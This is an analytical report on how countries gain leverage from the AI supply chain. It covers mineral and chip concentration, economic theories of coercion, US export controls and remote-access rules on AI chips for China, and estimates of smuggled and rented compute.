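# How Countries Gain Leverage from the AI Supply Chain: Compute, Minerals, Energy, Finance, Talent, Data and Regulation

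## What the AI supply chain is and when control of it gives leverage

The AI supply chain consists of the materials, machines, services and skills used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It extends from mines and refineries through chip factories and data centres to the companies that train AI models and the people who use them. No country controls every part of it, so governments depend on one another for AI. Several have used that dependence to bargain, by withholding an input, threatening to withhold it, or offering it in return for something they want.

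Leverage is the ability to make another government or firm do something it would rather not do, by threatening a loss or offering a gain. Controlling an important input is not enough to give a country leverage. Much depends on what the other side can do without the input, how long it would take to replace, and how much a cut-off would hurt the country that imposed it.

### From minerals to users

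Economists call the raw-material end of a supply chain upstream and the customer's end downstream. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI in these terms, as a series of stages that each feed the next. Minerals are furthest upstream. Chips need silicon, gallium and tungsten, and the equipment that powers data centres needs copper, graphite and rare earths. Refineries have to turn ore into usable material, often in a different country from the one that mined it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 73 per cent of the world's cobalt, while China refines 79 per cent of it.

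The most demanding step in making chips is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines for it. Other companies supply silicon wafers and chip design software. According to Akimitsu, 92 per cent of leading-edge processor manufacturing takes place in Taiwan.

The most important product for AI is the AI accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working part. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does about 90 per cent of this packaging.

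Compute is the processing capacity of accelerators installed in data centres. Much of it belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale and rent computing to others. AI developers use compute to train a model and then to run it whenever someone gives it a task. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model, while others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

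Electricity, money, skilled people, data and rules affect more than one stage of the supply chain. Chip factories and data centres both need electricity, and new supply depends on grids and permits as well as fuel. Investors have to pay for these facilities long before they earn any revenue. Skilled people have know-how that does not come with shipped goods, and AI models are trained on data. Rules determine who may sell what to whom. An export control requires a government licence to sell or transfer an item abroad. The American foreign direct product rule extends that requirement to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. US chip rules set their thresholds in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. Rules also govern entry to a market, so even a government with no chip industry may control access that foreign AI companies want.

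### Skill, profit and coercion

Discussions of AI power often conflate being good at something, making money from it and being able to coerce others with it. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models (the most capable of their time) that Akimitsu counts for 2025, and American organisations released 68. This is evidence of skill, but it gives a government little to threaten others with as long as customers can switch to a rival's model. Open-weight models are even harder to withdraw because copies are already on other people's machines.

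Profit is closer to power but still not the same thing. Economists usually define economic power as the ability to charge more than cost. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, define it more broadly as the ability to get a government or firm to do something it would otherwise avoid, such as paying a higher price, changing a vote at the United Nations or refusing to sell to a third country. A company can earn very large margins and still lack this broader power if its buyers could manage without it.

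But small sales can give a country great leverage. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations gives an example in *How to Fight an Economic War* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that a 30 per cent disruption to American supplies of one of those elements, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. That figure is a projection, but even a tenth of it would far exceed China's export earnings.

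A firm that controls part of the supply chain can profit from it, but a government can use that control to coerce other countries only if it can order the firm to stop selling.

### Unequal dependence and control of hubs

The modern theory of economic leverage begins with Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), written to explain how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the war. Adam Smith had expected free trade to end this kind of dependence, because commerce would run "in a great number of small channels" and nobody would need to fear losing any one of them. Hirschman shared Smith's dislike of mercantilism but not this conclusion, as Clayton and colleagues recount. Both parties gain from voluntary trade, but they need not gain equally. If trade between two countries makes up 40 per cent of the smaller one's exports and 2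 per cent of the larger one's, losing it would be a crisis for the smaller country but only a nuisance for the larger one, and both governments would know this even if neither made a threat.

Hirschman also saw a defensive use of trade. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen describes this "supply effect" as a country using trade to build up stocks and shifting its purchases to reliable partners, so that others have less to threaten it with. Chip subsidies and mineral stockpiles are present-day versions.

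Hirschman wrote mainly about pairs of countries, while *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) focuses on networks that connect many countries. These networks tend to develop hubs, because a newcomer gains most by connecting to whatever everybody else already uses, which makes that hub more attractive to the next newcomer. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send payment instructions, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that built it wanted efficiency and did not intend to create a tool of foreign policy.

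According to Farrell and Newman, a state with authority over a hub can deny an adversary access, which they call the chokepoint effect, and can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, the state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the order. In their case study of financial messaging, the United States and its allies, acting together, could both collect information and shut others out. In their study of the internet, American authorities could oblige companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for excluding another country from the network.

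Farrell and Newman's theory excludes ordinary commodity markets, where many sellers compete and no shared infrastructure is necessary, and treats reliance on a single foreign supplier as a separate, older source of power. This distinction matters for AI because payment systems and cloud platforms look like the hubs in their theory, while a refined metal with one dominant producer looks more like Hirschman's unequal trade. The producer can cut off customers but can't see much of what they are doing. No single country holds the advantage. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China could weaponize economic networks. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later Foreign Affairs cover story, describes the United States learning what it is like to be a target.

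### When a target gives in

None of this settles how much a government can actually ask for. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, published in the journal *Econometrica*, build their answer on a simple condition. A target complies only if it is at least as well off complying as refusing:

value of complying ≥ value of refusing

The right-hand side is the target's outside option, meaning what it can still do if it refuses the demand and loses the input. Suppose a country gets 100 units of benefit a year from an imported input and could get 70 from the best replacement. It will accept a demand that takes away less than 30 units and reject one that takes away more. If the country improves its replacement until it yields 90, that limit falls to 10, even though the supplier is as large and skilled as before.

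A country can influence another by threatening to make refusal worse or by offering to make compliance better. In the simple model of their 2025 survey, Clayton and colleagues find that a given sum of aid buys more from a poor country than from a rich one. A threat to stop buying a country's exports works only where other buyers are scarce. Carrying out a threat also hurts the country that made it, so the target may doubt that it would follow through. But a government that deals with many targets over many years may accept a loss today to build a reputation that makes the next target take its threats seriously.

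The *Econometrica* model emphasizes joint threats, which tie several relationships together. It assumes that international contracts are hard to enforce, so borrowers and buyers honor them for fear of losing future business. Suppose a country buys equipment on easily enforced terms and also wants foreign loans, which nobody can make it repay. It would gain 5 by defaulting and lose 3 by being cut off from future loans, so it would default, and lenders who foresee this will not lend. If one powerful state coordinates the equipment makers and the lenders so that a default on the loans ends both relationships, the country would lose 10 by defaulting. It will then repay, and the lenders will lend. The coordinating state has made this lending possible, and it can ask for concessions up to the value of the resulting gain. Clayton and colleagues apply this reasoning to China's Belt and Road Initiative,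 which packages loans with infrastructure and trade.

In this model, power therefore rests partly on a service that the target wants. A blunter threat is to cut off anyone who refuses the demand. The *Econometrica* article covers this only as an extension in its appendix, but it is central to the 2025 survey and closer to what most people mean by export controls.

### Why the last few per cent matter

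How much does a cut-off hurt? A standard model in trade economics gives a rough idea. It assumes that buyers spread their spending over several suppliers and can switch among them with a constant degree of ease, *e*, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. A high *e* means that the suppliers' products are nearly interchangeable. If suppliers with a combined share *s* of the buyer's spending disappear, the cost of getting the same amount of useful input rises by a factor of

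(1 − *s*)^(−1/(*e* − 1))

The expression follows from the price index in the 2025 survey. Removing those suppliers leaves a fraction 1 − *s* of the index's terms, and the exponent determines how much that loss of choice raises cost.

| Share of supply lost | Cost factor if switching is fairly easy (*e* = 5) | Cost factor if switching is hard (*e* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.2 | 2 |
| 85 per cent | 1.6 | 6.7 |
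| 95 per cent | 2.1 | 20 |

With *e* at 2, the factor rises by a quarter when control goes from 50 to 60 per cent, but it triples when control goes from 85 to 95 per cent, because the alternative supply shrinks from 15 per cent of the market to 5. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real AI input. The model holds *e* fixed, whereas real buyers can substitute little in the first month and much more after five years. It also leaves out the losses of the country that imposes the cut-off. The model fails when *e* is 1 or less, because inputs are then complements, like flour and an oven, and losing one of them stops production altogether.

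*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, argues that a target has almost nowhere else to go when the dominant power controls 95 per cent of the market, but has meaningful options at 85 per cent. A rival supplier therefore does most of its damage to the dominant power's leverage as it grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the market. With *e* at 2, that growth cuts the cost factor from 100 to 10, and a further rise to 20 per cent only halves it. The article gives the example of Russia, which developed its own payment system and linked up with Chinese ones after 2014, and then withstood the financial sanctions of 2022 better than many had expected. The example fits the argument but does not isolate the effect of the payment systems, since a 2025 survey by Clayton and colleagues notes that China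 and India also kept buying Russian oil and gas.

The same arithmetic gives a second reason for combining threats. Suppose two countries each supply 40 per cent of an input, and *e* is 5. If one stops selling, the buyer's cost rises by about 14 per cent. If both stop, it rises by about 50 per cent, far more than twice as much, because the buyer can no longer turn to one to replace the other. This is why a country with a large but incomplete share works so hard to get other suppliers to restrict sales too. The effect does not apply to strict complements. A data centre without accelerators is already idle, so threatening its memory supply as well adds little.

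### Telling a chokepoint from a lead

Fishman defines a chokepoint as an input that meets three conditions. One country or close coalition almost monopolises it, it cannot soon be replaced, and withholding it hurts the target far more than the country or coalition that withholds it.

Fishman puts the market share needed for leverage near 90 per cent. The United States, the world's largest importer, takes only about 13 per cent of global imports, so a country that lost the American market could still sell to nearly everyone else. US tariffs cut Brazil's and China's sales to America in 2025, but both countries still set records for total exports.

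Even a large market share is not enough to give a country leverage if other producers can enter quickly. China supplied roughly three-quarters of America's imported medical masks in January 2020, and its export curbs emptied American shelves. Within a year, US factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, which take little capital or expertise to make. Fishman contrasts masks with rare-earth mines, which typically take nine years to reach production.

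Leverage also requires that a disruption hurt the target much more than the country imposing it. The United States has less leverage over Canada than Canada's export dependence suggests, because American refineries, power grids and car plants rely on Canadian supplies. Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States and could not redirect them soon, yet by December 2025 the effective US tariff on Canada was 3.1 per cent, the lowest among America's main trading partners.

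Fishman counts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, a little over 85 per cent, as a near monopoly. Clayton and colleagues use 85 per cent as their example of a share at which some leverage has already been lost. The table above suggests that both can be right, because leverage depends on how easily buyers can switch to substitutes as well as on market share. Losing 85 per cent of supply multiplies costs nearly sevenfold if switching is hard, but raises them by about 60 per cent if it is easy.

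### What the pressure is for

Governments apply economic pressure for different goals, and a measure that serves one may defeat another. Some sanctions only express disapproval. Fishman focuses more on the two goals that matter most for AI. One is to weaken a rival by denying it technology, capital or markets. The other is to change the rival's policy, either by deterrence, which tries to prevent a step, or by compellence, which tries to reverse a step already taken.

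Whether a government should cut off supply early depends on its aim. To deter an attack, it should let its rival grow dependent and keep the threat in reserve, because it can't deter the rival with a cutoff it has already imposed. To weaken the rival, it should cut off supply before the rival has built up stocks and learned to make its own. Fishman sees both aims in Washington's debate over AI chips for China, where one camp wants to slow Chinese AI and another wants Chinese firms to depend on American products. He also warns against tightening restrictions gradually, which gives the target time to adapt between steps.

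Whether a measure succeeded therefore depends on its purpose. If an export control was meant to slow a rival's AI industry, the right evidence is how far and for how long the industry fell behind, even if the rival refused to change its foreign policy. If the aim was a concession, damage to the rival's industry is only a means of getting one and may not have worked. Success is also hard to measure because, as Clayton and colleagues point out, the most effective threats never have to be carried out, so they leave little trace in trade figures.

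### How concentrated the chain is

Each of these tests requires some measure of who controls what. Akimitsu compares the stages of the chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which Hirschman devised in the 1945 book to study trade between nations. The index is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

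| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Unit that Akimitsu measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19 per cent (top firm) | about 1,150 | firms |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63 per cent (top three firms) | 1,410 | firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57 per cent (top firm) | 4,174 | firms |
| Cobalt refining | 79 per cent (China) | 6,241 | countries |
| Advanced packaging | 90 per cent (TSMC) | 8,100 | firms |
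| Rare-earth processing | 90 per cent (China) | 8,100 | countries |
| Graphite processing | 93 per cent (China) | 8,649 | countries |
| Gallium production | 99 per cent (China) | 9,804 | countries |
| EUV lithography machines | 100 per cent (ASML) | about 10,000 | firms |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises further upstream, away from the models that get most of regulators' attention. This is broadly true, but there are exceptions. Copper mining, for example, is at the very start of the chain but has a concentration score of 1,206, lower than that of cloud computing.

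When an input is essential but makes up little of a product's cost, the danger from an upstream monopoly is lost supply rather than a higher price. A small change in an input's price affects the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip less than one per cent more expensive. Chipmakers could easily pay that, but they could not make the chip without the gallium. Stockpiles and second sources therefore protect buyers of such minerals more than a bigger budget does.

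Akimitsu also finds that ore reserves are always more widely spread across countries than refining. China processes 93 per cent of the world's graphite but holds 32 per cent of the reserves. Dominance in refining comes from investment in refineries, and other countries can in principle copy it, though this takes years.

Several scores in the table are simply the square of the leading share beside them (8,100 is 90 squared, 6,241 is 79 squared and 8,649 is 93 squared), so they add no information. A more serious problem is that some rows compare firms and others compare countries, which can reverse the result. In Akimitsu's own figures, developers of frontier models score about 500 when counted as firms and more than 5,000 when grouped by nationality. The cloud computing score would also rise if it were calculated by country. Fishman puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and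 Oracle above 70 per cent, and all four are American, so the score would be at least 4,900 instead of 1,410. The country figure is usually the relevant one for judging what one government can do to another, and by that measure the downstream end of the chain is much more concentrated than it appears in the table.

The score for model use is the least reliable. It rests on a single day's traffic, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. It therefore leaves out people who use a model through its maker's own app. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and acknowledges that high concentration need not mean market power where new firms can enter easily or buyers have strong bargaining power.

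## American controls on AI chips for China

Nvidia's dominance of the AI chip market gives the US government its most direct leverage over China's AI industry. Since October 2022 Washington has refused China the best chips, licensed weaker ones, asked for a share of the revenue and, from November 2026, restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in other countries. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are mainly aimed at AI, and cover chips only because advanced models need so many of them. On that reading, the controls are meant to weaken a rival. The licences of 2025 and 2026 had more to do with revenue and bargaining, and they undercut that earlier purpose.

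### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the first rules in October 2022. They required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore comply by reducing only the data speed, as it did with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market that calculated just as fast.

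BIS closed the gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection test, set limits on total processing performance (TPP) and on performance relative to chip area, and extended licensing requirements to dozens of countries through which chips might travel to China. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has less than a sixth of that TPP. This was the second time Nvidia had designed around a published limit. The H20 was poor at training models, but it had faster memory than the H100, which matters a great deal for running finished models (inference).

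The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes it as a tiered worldwide licensing system with new controls on the parameters of some AI models. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries received a quota equal to about 50,000 H100s, and China remained barred. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced days before that deadline that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It promised a replacement, but for the next eighteen months exporters could not be sure which parts of the old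 rule still applied.

### Weaker chips for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, changed its mind in July, and in August said it expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* says that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter it reported in August. That quarter had ended in July, before any licences arrived, so the lack of sales resulted from the American ban. The next quarter, when Nvidia had licences but sold only about $50 million of H20s, is better evidence of Chinese reluctance to buy.

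Chinese officials had been discouraging buyers. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing proposals in Congress to make advanced chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, or hidden ways to control them remotely. Officials then advised companies to avoid the H20, and in September they reportedly told the largest technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. The Chinese government wanted customers for Huawei, so the complaint served its interests, but it also had some basis. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, recommends location verification as a way to catch smuggled chips, and a Chinese buyer might well wonder whether such a chip could also respond to other remote commands.

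The H200 was a better offer than the H20, with almost seven times its TPP and the same TPP as the H100. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China if the government received 25 per cent of the sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits are just high enough to include the H200 and its AMD competitor, the MI325X. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on Chinese computing power, lists the conditions: the exporter must show that American buyers will not lose out, the Chinese customer must adopt procedures that support the export rules, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. Bringing the chips into the country for testing also let the government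 collect its share as an import tariff.

Beijing reportedly told companies to buy Nvidia's H200 only where they needed it, then approved some large orders. By late November 2026, shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H200, had halted. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes a Chinese analyst who expects a long halt to speed up the move to domestic chips.

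The two offers show that the Chinese government's alternatives to American chips matter more than those of Chinese companies. A Chinese AI company may prefer an H20 to anything Huawei sells, but the government also has to consider that each H20 takes a sale from a domestic chipmaker that needs the revenue to improve. It can therefore refuse a chip that its own companies want, and it refused the weaker of the two chips more firmly than the stronger one.

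### Why renting remained legal

A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent one. A developer in Beijing, for example, could train a model on chips in Malaysia without the chips leaving Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

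For years, BIS did not attach conditions about remote use to its chip licences, although it could have. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that leaving cloud access open to Chinese companies was strategically useful because it let American officials see what those companies were doing, preserved the market share of American cloud firms and allowed Washington to threaten to cut off access later. The visibility and the threat are the panopticon and chokepoint effects that Farrell and Newman described in financial networks.

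Chinese companies' legal rentals of Nvidia chips through overseas clouds came under growing pressure during 2026. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January, but a bill was still waiting in the Senate in November. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was mapping the rentals after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew attention to them. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that by early November Nvidia was pressing its cloud partners to meet a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had meanwhile reached $2.8 million.

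Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of supplying Chinese customers. Nvidia reinstated him later that month. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, cites reports that Commerce had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and that Commerce had delayed sanctions despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Within days of the resignation, Commerce issued a rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Commerce had long had the legal power to act but had been unwilling to use it.

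### The rule of November 2026

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision applies to anyone who exports a controlled AI chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within one. They need a licence if they know the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute, meaning more than 12,000,000 TPP, to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

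At about 15,800 TPP each, that is roughly 760 H100s or H200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Only about 330 of the newer B200 chips, each rated at around 36,000, are enough to reach the threshold. According to CSIS, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 processors. Those were A100s, each rated at about 5,000, so the threshold is about a tenth of that cluster's total rating. Any company training a frontier model would exceed it many times over.

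The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one cluster among buildings. Smaller rentals at unconnected sites still appear to be allowed. These would suit a company running finished models, which can answer users from many places, better than one training a large model on thousands of chips at once. This fits the rule's stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), of stopping companies in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

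Two further provisions make the licence requirement harder to avoid. A data centre that starts with permitted customers and later takes on Chinese ones can trigger it, even if the centre's owner had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply. Suppliers also have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

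Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily switch off a chip in Malaysia, so it threatens to restrict the operator's supply of the next generation of chips. That threat matters most to businesses that must keep buying new chips and has little force against a company that plans to sell up. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

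The second part requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence rules and the addition of their companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

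The third part tightens checks on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Chinese designers can try to obtain advanced processors by ordering through firms outside China. TSMC also made processors for the Chinese designer Sophgo that later turned up in a Huawei accelerator. Since early 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise or BIS trusts the designer. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. It also formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

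The controls still leave a large gap, because a Chinese company can build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment explains that BIS has few tools to stop this because a sale of chips within the country is not an export.

Suppliers reacted before any licence deadline. According to Korean press reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries. Banks reportedly suspended loans for related projects, and operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the Entity List. The rule may also send some chips to more worrying buyers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that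 a dealer, GPU Mart, attributed a surge in B300 sales to the rule, and that a vendor in Shenzhen described selling to Russians and Iranians as well. Rented chips become harder to trace once they leave their data centres for the resale market.

### How many chips get through

Researchers cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they look for evidence of them in other records. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government documents, South-East Asian trade data and company registers to identify purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through South-East Asia and a network of companies behind an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. Such records are good evidence that particular routes exist, but they reveal little about how many chips are smuggled in total.

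Trade statistics give a rough estimate of chip smuggling to China through Malaysia. If exporters don't declare chips when they leave Malaysia, China's recorded imports should exceed Malaysia's recorded exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' figures for the same trade seldom agree.

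Nanos and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, apply the same idea to Taiwan and reach a much larger figure. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary machine. SemiAnalysis estimates that the suspicious trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026, and that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total.

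The public data support only part of that total. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys about 27,500 servers. If each held eight accelerators and drew 14 kilowatts, they would account for roughly 0.4 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years and other routes, the largest of which SemiAnalysis believes is re-exports from the United States. SemiAnalysis bases this on private sources and a supply-chain model that it sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check the total.

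Renting chips abroad probably gives China more compute than smuggling does. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, forecast in October 2026 that the compute available to China would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million in 2027. The total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. According to ServerNews, rented capacity would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than two-fifths of the overall increase. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) puts the rented share at nearly a third and the smuggled share at 7 per cent at the end of 2027. American-designed chips would provide about 65 per cent of the total, so legal purchases would make up roughly a quarter of it.

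IFP made this forecast before the November rule, so it is an estimate of what the rule could take away. Its smuggling share also looks low compared with SemiAnalysis's figure. IFP's 7 per cent of 8.8 million is about 600,000 H100-equivalents. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts, so SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would run nearly 1.2 million H100s, and newer chips would provide even more computing power for the same electricity.

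Two essays in the newsletter ChinaTalk show how uncertain all such totals are. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used shipments, smuggling reports, domestic output and cloud access to estimate China's compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with a wide margin of error. A companion piece estimated how much compute China's AI services need and reached 2.8 million. This agreement gives only limited support to either figure, because the companion piece's author already knew the first result and admits to a good deal of guesswork.

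### What China can make itself

How much a cut-off would hurt China in the long run depends on the chips it makes itself. Huawei is the largest Chinese producer of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates, according to ServerNews, that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates 4 per cent for 2026, on generous assumptions about Huawei's production, and 2 per cent for 2027 even if Huawei doubles its output to four million chips. Nvidia's output is growing faster, and its chips are more powerful. David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's best chip is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks it could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

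Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, which foreign suppliers dominate, as the main obstacle to China's production of AI chips. The supply of processors is less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if it gave all its suitable capacity to them. Growth in Chinese memory production could therefore raise AI chip output faster than Huawei's current production figures suggest.

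Electricity does not hold Huawei back either. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and Huawei's documents to study a campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment but has only about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye expect the campus to stay far behind until at least 2028.

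Chinese sources tend to question how much this gap matters rather than whether it exists. Tao's article in the state-run *Global Times* quotes the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang as expecting the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time". Xiang says advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck, but believes China can match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap. Another analyst, Chen Jing, says Huawei and Cambricon chips can already do many of the inference tasks for which companies wanted the H200. Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. It said in February that its accelerators outsold Nvidia's in China, but this is a modest achievement because both governments had largely closed that market to Nvidia.

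So domestic chips can replace imports in running models sooner than in training the most advanced ones. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls also raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by 60 per cent. This is a serious handicap, but a rich company or a state can pay for it. The same analysis relies on reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Multiplied together, the two differences would give American companies 6.4 times as much new compute as Chinese ones, mostly because of higher spending. The controls may also explain part of the spending gap, since they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

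### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group compares the installed compute in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, wherever it is. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through American hyperscalers. In its strict scenario, the US government enforces the rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

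| US policy | American lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double America's compute lead over China in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If American compute is unchanged, Chinese firms' compute would have to fall by half. By IFP's figures, rented and smuggled chips together make up about 39 per cent of that compute. Removing them would raise the lead to nearly 10 times, so the rest of the increase would have to come from the H200 licences and other measures. This is plausible, but it assumes very good enforcement, and chips already smuggled into China will keep working.

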